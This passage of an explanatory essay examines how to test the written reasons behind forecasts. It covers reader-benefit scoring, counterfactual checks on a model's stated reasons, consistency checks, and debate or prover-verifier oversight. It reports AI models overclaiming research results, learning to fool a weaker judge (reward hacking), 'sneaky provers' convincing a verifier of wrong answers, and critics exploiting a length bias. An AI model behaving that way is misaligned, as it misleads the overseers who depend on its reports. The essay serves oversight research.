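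The agents could improve their methods by repeatedly testing them against the benchmarks, which a strategic adviser can't do. They may also have learned to suit the benchmarks, though their methods worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in longer behavioural tests. Chen and colleagues distinguish this work from problems that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgment can let an AI researcher's errors through.

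Measured results can also be much worse than an AI model's account of them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Researchers can check such claims against the measured results, but a board reading an AI-written plan for entering a new market has no results to check.

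### How far do the tournament findings carry over?

Tournament findings about readers probably apply to strategic advice better than the findings about accuracy do. Raters in ACE liked long, factual rationales before they knew any outcome, so the lack of an outcome is no reason to expect different tastes. The complaints about headings in intelligence reports suggest that a checklist can create new tastes.

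Some warning signs should carry over too. Karvetski and colleagues defined their sixty reasoning patterns without reference to particular topics so that others might use them on different kinds of analysis. A memo is probably worse if its writer reduces a pay dispute to a single cause or never looks for evidence against the proposal, whatever the reader's goals. Advice also contains forecasts that the owner can score, such as the adviser's 20% chance of a strike after the offer, and an adviser who is careless about q is probably careless about p as well.

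But the most useful sign of accuracy in ACE was whether the rationale matched the forecast's probability, and a recommendation often has no probability. One-sidedness is also harder to interpret in strategic advice. A forecaster who cites evidence for only one side has probably neglected the other, but a consultant may have weighed both carefully and then written the case for the option that the client had to approve.

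The writers' incentives also differ. ACE forecasters gained little by disguising a hunch, whereas consultants and bank analysts may earn their living partly by sounding convincing. Forecasters also learned regularly how their questions had resolved, but strategic advisers may go a whole career without comparable feedback, so their idea of a good argument could become very different from what works.

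Averaging also helps less with strategic advice. In ACE, ratings identified good forecasters moderately well, but only when averaged over many rationales. A chief executive considering a merger may have one memo from an adviser and two colleagues to read it. The correlation between ratings and accuracy for single forecasts was weak, but partly because of luck in the outcomes. A memo's true worth doesn't depend on luck, so that correlation can't simply be applied to memos. The correlation between their grades and their worth could be higher, or it could be zero.

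One way to find out would be to have experts rate the written case for every research proposal before anyone tries it, and then run all the proposals, including the ones the experts rejected. Running the rejected ones is essential because an organisation that tries only the best-argued proposals never learns what the others would have achieved.

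## How can a rationale be tested instead of only read?

There are cheaper ways to test a rationale than carrying out its advice, and most of them also work for ordinary forecasts. They are useful because running every research proposal, including the ones experts rejected, is expensive, and a merger can't be repeated.

### Fix the forecast first

A simple precaution is to have forecasters lock in a probability before writing any reasons, then score the two separately. The probability gets a Brier score once the question resolves, and readers who know neither the probability nor the outcome grade the rationale. Separate scores let an organisation recognise both a lucky guess with poor reasons and a well-supported forecast that missed. Chai and colleagues call outcomes an incomplete measure of reasoning because of these two cases.

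Locking the forecast before the rationale is written stops writers from changing it to a number that is easier to defend. Without the lock, Mara might write 60% when she believes 80% because she can find only a paragraph of support. Her rationale could still be unfaithful, since she can invent reasons for a number she copied from a market. Locking could also leave her with a worse forecast if working through the reasons would have improved it. To check, the firm can ask for a second forecast after she has written the rationale and score both. To separate the effect of writing from the effect of a second look, it could have her reconsider some forecasts without writing anything.

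The ACE organisers hid the probability from readers, so readers couldn't notice when it didn't fit the text. That mismatch was one of the best warning signs in ACE. Readers could instead grade the text and guess the probability it supports before seeing the real one. If they guess 40% on average and Mara said 80%, something other than her written reasons probably accounts for much of her forecast.

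### Measure what readers gain

Instead of asking readers how good a rationale is, an organisation can measure how much it improves their forecasts. Each reader forecasts before and after reading, and the rationale earns

benefit = reader's Brier score before − reader's Brier score after

In the logistics example, the manager initially puts the chance of a strike at 50%, when the true chance is 80%. The table compares four texts the manager might read.

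| Text | Reviewer's grade | Manager's new forecast | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished page arguing for 20% | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Gossip about the union leader's holiday | 1 | 25% | −0.21 |
| Plain account of the failed pay talks | 3 | 70% | +0.08 |
| The same account, calling a strike certain | 3 | 100% | +0.05 |

A reward based on ratings would favour the polished page, and a reward for persuasion would favour the claim of certainty, which moves the manager furthest. Measuring reader benefit favours the plain account. This measure needs many questions because luck affects the result in any one case. Moving to 70% raises the measured benefit by 0.16 if the strike happens and lowers it by 0.24 if it doesn't.

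The test also needs a comparison group, because a bare forecast can help readers too. If the manager would have moved to 65% after seeing only "80%", the number alone accounts for about 0.07 of the improvement, and the reasons add only about 0.01. In the 2017 ACE data, which had no such group, some of the readers' improvement may have come from the deadline getting closer.

A writer could exploit this reward by exaggerating to cautious readers. Suppose the manager starts at 50% and always moves halfway towards the writer's number. An honest 80% brings the manager to 65%, but a false 100% brings them to 75%, which is closer to 80% and earns the writer 0.02 more. Scoring the writer's own forecast as well would remove the temptation here, because the writer would lose 0.04 on average by saying 100% instead of 80%.

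The closest experiment used a different task: people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares explanations from a model trained on readers' decisions with explanations from a model trained on human approval. On texts written by people, readers were right 66.6% of the time with explanations trained on decisions, 63.0% with those trained on approval, and 55.2% with no explanation. On these texts alone, the lead over approval training could be due to chance, but across human and AI texts together, the explanations trained on decisions helped readers more than any alternative.

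That is encouraging, although these readers' answers could be checked immediately. In forecasting, rewarding rationales that help readers requires waiting for outcomes, and it doesn't show whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

### Change a decisive reason

Faithfulness needs a different test. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose checking a model's description of its own behaviour against that behaviour. This is easy if a forecasting rationale includes a numerical claim.

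Suppose the language model that replaced Mara forecasts an 80% chance of a strike and gives the failed pay talks as the decisive reason. The firm first asks the model what its forecast would be if the talks had resumed, and gets 40%. The firm then edits the briefing so that the talks have resumed, and runs the model 20 times from scratch. If the forecasts average 76%, the talks were not decisive. If lowering the market price in the briefing brings the average down to 45%, the price affected the forecast far more than the rationale indicated.

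Asking for the number in advance avoids a weakness of the article-removal test, in which Sarfati and colleagues had to judge from changes in wording whether the reasoning reflected a missing article. Here the firm only has to compare two probabilities, but it still needs repeated runs to tell an effect from random variation.

Some results will be ambiguous. If the firm changes the briefing so that the talks have resumed but leaves in a market price that implies a strike is likely, the model may reasonably give the news about the talks little weight. Changing the price too would make the briefing more believable, but then the firm couldn't tell which change had moved the forecast. A forecast can also rest on two reasons that are each sufficient, so changing only one makes little difference.

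Models can learn to predict how their own answers would change if part of their input were missing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to do this and checked its predictions against its actual answers. Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers better than a different model with the same training did, so it seems to have had some information about itself that the other model lacked.

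Pres and colleagues' distinction between self-description and self-alignment implies that a model rewarded for passing this test might either learn to describe its forecasts correctly or change its forecasts to fit its descriptions. In the second case, a model that describes the talks as decisive would start treating them as decisive. This would make its rationale faithful, but its forecasts would get worse if the market price is the better guide.

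### Look for probabilities that can't all be right

Forecasts of related events can contradict one another, and a reader can detect this without waiting for the outcomes. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second chance can't be higher than the first.

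A bettor could make a certain profit from this mistake with a set of bets that philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose the system will buy or sell, at its own probabilities, tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. The bettor buys a ticket on the candidate winning by at least 1% for 40 cents and sells the system a ticket on a win of at least 5% for 50 cents, which leaves the bettor 10 cents ahead. If the candidate wins by 5% or more, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel out. If the candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5%, only the bettor's ticket pays, which adds $1 to the profit. Otherwise, neither ticket pays and the bettor keeps the 10 cents.

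Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed profits of this kind to measure inconsistency. They wrote ten checks, such as whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and applied them to models available at the time. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for more than half of the pairs. A total of 110% would count as a failure.

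Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation varied with the consistency check used. One of the best checks compared the chance that two events both happen with the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Inconsistency on this check correlated with Brier scores at .92 on questions from forecasting sites and .71 on questions based on news articles. For the check that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 1, the correlations were .60 and −.36.

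Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a similar link between consistency and accuracy in newer models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they had 15 models forecast the next day's movements of unnamed stocks. By exploiting inconsistencies in the forecasts, a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model and 20 cents against the least consistent. The models' rankings by consistency and accuracy correlated at .91, although the differences in accuracy were small, with all Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Giving one model the company's name and a current headline made its forecasts less consistent, so more background information may lead to a better-informed rationale but more contradictory forecasts.

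These correlations compare whole models, and capable models are likely to be both consistent and accurate, so the correlations don't show that a consistent forecast is accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question will also pass several of the ten checks, including the one on opposites.

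Making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed better. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. They suggested using an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail, since a model could learn to satisfy any fixed list of checks. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a training method of this kind.

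The election example shows why repair is difficult. The obvious compromise is to set both chances to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the compromise makes it worse. The two forecasts are still closer to the truth overall, but that doesn't help someone who needed only the first.

Yuan and colleagues used rationales to decide which forecast probabilities to change. They had GPT-5.1 search for news and forecast a question along with several related ones. A smaller model, trained partly on real outcomes, then used all the forecasts and their rationales to revise the probabilities.

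| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of ordering, as in the 1% and 5% example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest change that makes the numbers consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of the methods removed every violation of this kind, but one of them made the forecasts worse. When the researchers removed the trained model's reasons, its improvement in accuracy shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

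This is some of the best evidence that written reasons contain useful information missing from the probability, but it doesn't show that the reasons were faithful. The text also reported what GPT-5.1 had found in its searches, so the second model may have gained more from the facts than from the arguments. The prompt listed the probability before the reasoning, so the reasons may have been useful even though GPT-5.1 wrote them after its number.

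*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested consistency by comparing the probabilities a model gave to different outcomes of one event, and most models did very well. But a model that sees all the outcomes together can make its probabilities consistent, so asking each question in a fresh session is a more revealing test.

### Score the steps that resolve sooner

A rationale for a distant event usually depends on nearer ones, which the writer can turn into forecasts of their own. Suppose Mara's case for a June strike is that the union will probably ballot its members in April. She puts the chance of a ballot at 90%, the chance of a strike after a ballot at 85%, and the chance of a strike without one at 35%. Her forecast for June must then be

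0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80

If she had given these three numbers and a forecast of 60%, a reader could have rejected the set immediately. Paleka and colleagues also use this check.

In April the union holds its ballot, and Mara's 90% earns an excellent Brier score of 0.01. But that score is little evidence about whether the union will strike. Unions sometimes hold ballots to strengthen their hand in negotiations, and perhaps only 40% of ballots at ports like this one lead to a strike. In that case her June forecast should have been about 40% from the start. Her sub-forecast was right, but she would have misjudged how likely a ballot was to lead to a strike. The firm couldn't check that from April's news, only by following what happened after ballots at many ports.

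Writers can also choose sub-forecasts that are easy and irrelevant. Mara could predict that the union will hold its annual meeting, be right, and look like a careful forecaster. The answer to a useful sub-forecast would change the main forecast a good deal. Mara's main forecast differs by 50 points depending on the ballot (85% against 35%), but the annual meeting doesn't affect it. Readers who disagree with her could help choose the questions, since they know which answers would change their minds.

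Sub-forecasts are also useful for testing people, because a person can't be rerun from scratch with an altered briefing. If the union announces there will be no ballot, Mara's forecast should fall from 80% to about 35%. If it falls only to 75%, either the ballot mattered less to her than she wrote or other news has offset the announcement. One case proves little, but a forecaster who rarely changes her forecast when her stated reasons fail is probably relying on something else.

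### Set a critic against the author

All these tests depend on someone knowing what to check. A critic with a reason to find fault can look for weak points, including evidence the author left out. In AI research, the best-known version is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

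*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) was an early success. Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

| Judges | No help | One adviser, right half the time | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
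| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making single advisers more persuasive lowered the accuracy of the model judges, but making both debaters more persuasive raised it, because the side with the right answer gained more. Persuasiveness was therefore useful when someone equally persuasive argued the other side. The task suited debate, though, because the story contained the answer to every question and the judges could trust the marked quotations. Forecasting questions, such as whether the dockworkers will strike, have no document that contains the answer.

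Prover-verifier training includes an opponent in the training itself. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes. The researchers then trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions and rewarded the larger model for convincing it, with correct solutions when the model played a "helpful prover" and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky prover".

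Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check. These solutions were still less accurate than those of the model trained only on correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. A separate prover trained only to convince the verifier could still exploit smaller verifiers until the fourth round.

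The method requires knowing which solutions are correct. A forecast's outcome is a poor substitute for that knowledge, because a sound case for an 80% chance of a strike would count as sneaky the one time in five that no strike happened.

### What later experiments found

Debate has since helped people on questions without a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which in effect measured reader benefit. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser who was right half the time left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). People's final Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Confidence probably explains part of that gap. Among people with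 mainstream views of the pandemic who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose more with a single adviser than with a debate, a difference that the share of correct answers doesn't reflect.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard a single adviser. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, and the gap between their final scores could be chance. Weaker AI judges gained little in most settings. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

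A critic seems to help AI judges only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, with a critic that could agree or disagree with a proposed solution. Judges became clearly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in three pairs and no better in two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

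That last result is useful because it is practical to attach one critique to every rationale. The first condition is harder to meet in forecasting. If the critic has read the same five articles as the judge, it may add confidence but no new information.

Debate also helps during training, if developers stop the critic from cheating. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems using a weaker judge's verdicts. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. This longer period of high accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

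In early runs, however, the critics learned to write ever longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. The judge favored longer text, as the ACE raters had, and adding a critic at first gave the model another way to exploit that preference.

One remedy is to reward a critique for improving the answer it critiques. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) contrasts a reward for how good a critique looks with one for whether the revised answer is better, according to a judge who never sees the critique. In forecasting, the second reward could be how much the forecaster's Brier score improves after revision.

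Another option is to have the two sides work out where they disagree instead of trying to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this approach beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges but did slightly worse with stronger ones. It may suit forecasting better than debate does, because the judge of a debate has to pick a side even when the right answer may be a probability such as 60%.

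The assumption that truth is easier to defend also looks weaker than it did in 2024. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for a true claim rather than a false one gave language models a smaller persuasive advantage than it gave people. The models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when listeners had little confidence in their own view, as is often the case for people who consult a forecaster.

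### Should forecasters publish their reasoning?

None of these tests is possible if the forecaster publishes only a number. Advocates of publishing more argue that the reasons behind a forecast are often more useful than the forecast itself. A minister can't check the reasoning behind a crowd's forecast of 30%, and adding a page of conflicting comments helps little. The advocates blame the incentives in tournaments, which score only the probabilities and ask dozens of questions to identify the best forecasters, leaving little time for each question.

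They want forecasters to publish their sources, arguments and, above all, models, meaning explicit calculations that others can alter. Mara's three numbers are a small model. A reader who thinks only 40% of ballots lead to strikes can replace her 85% and see the forecast fall from 80% to about 40%. Two people whose forecasts differ can then find out which number they disagree about, and the firm can reuse the calculation at the next port.

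Showing people a rationale can lead them to grade it by its appearance. ACE raters rewarded length, and forecasters who were judged on their process learned to earn better ratings without forecasting better. Training language models on rubrics may have the same effect. Including calculations in a rationale doesn't prevent this, because they can look rigorous while only justifying a figure the writer had already chosen.

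This is a good reason not to pay people, or train models, according to how their published rationales look. It's a weaker reason to keep the rationales private, since clients and managers who see only a number will judge the adviser by reputation and manner instead. An organisation can publish rationales but base rewards on locked forecasts and on how much readers' own forecasts improve. Writers may still try to impress readers, but they won't be rewarded for it unless those readers' forecasts improve.
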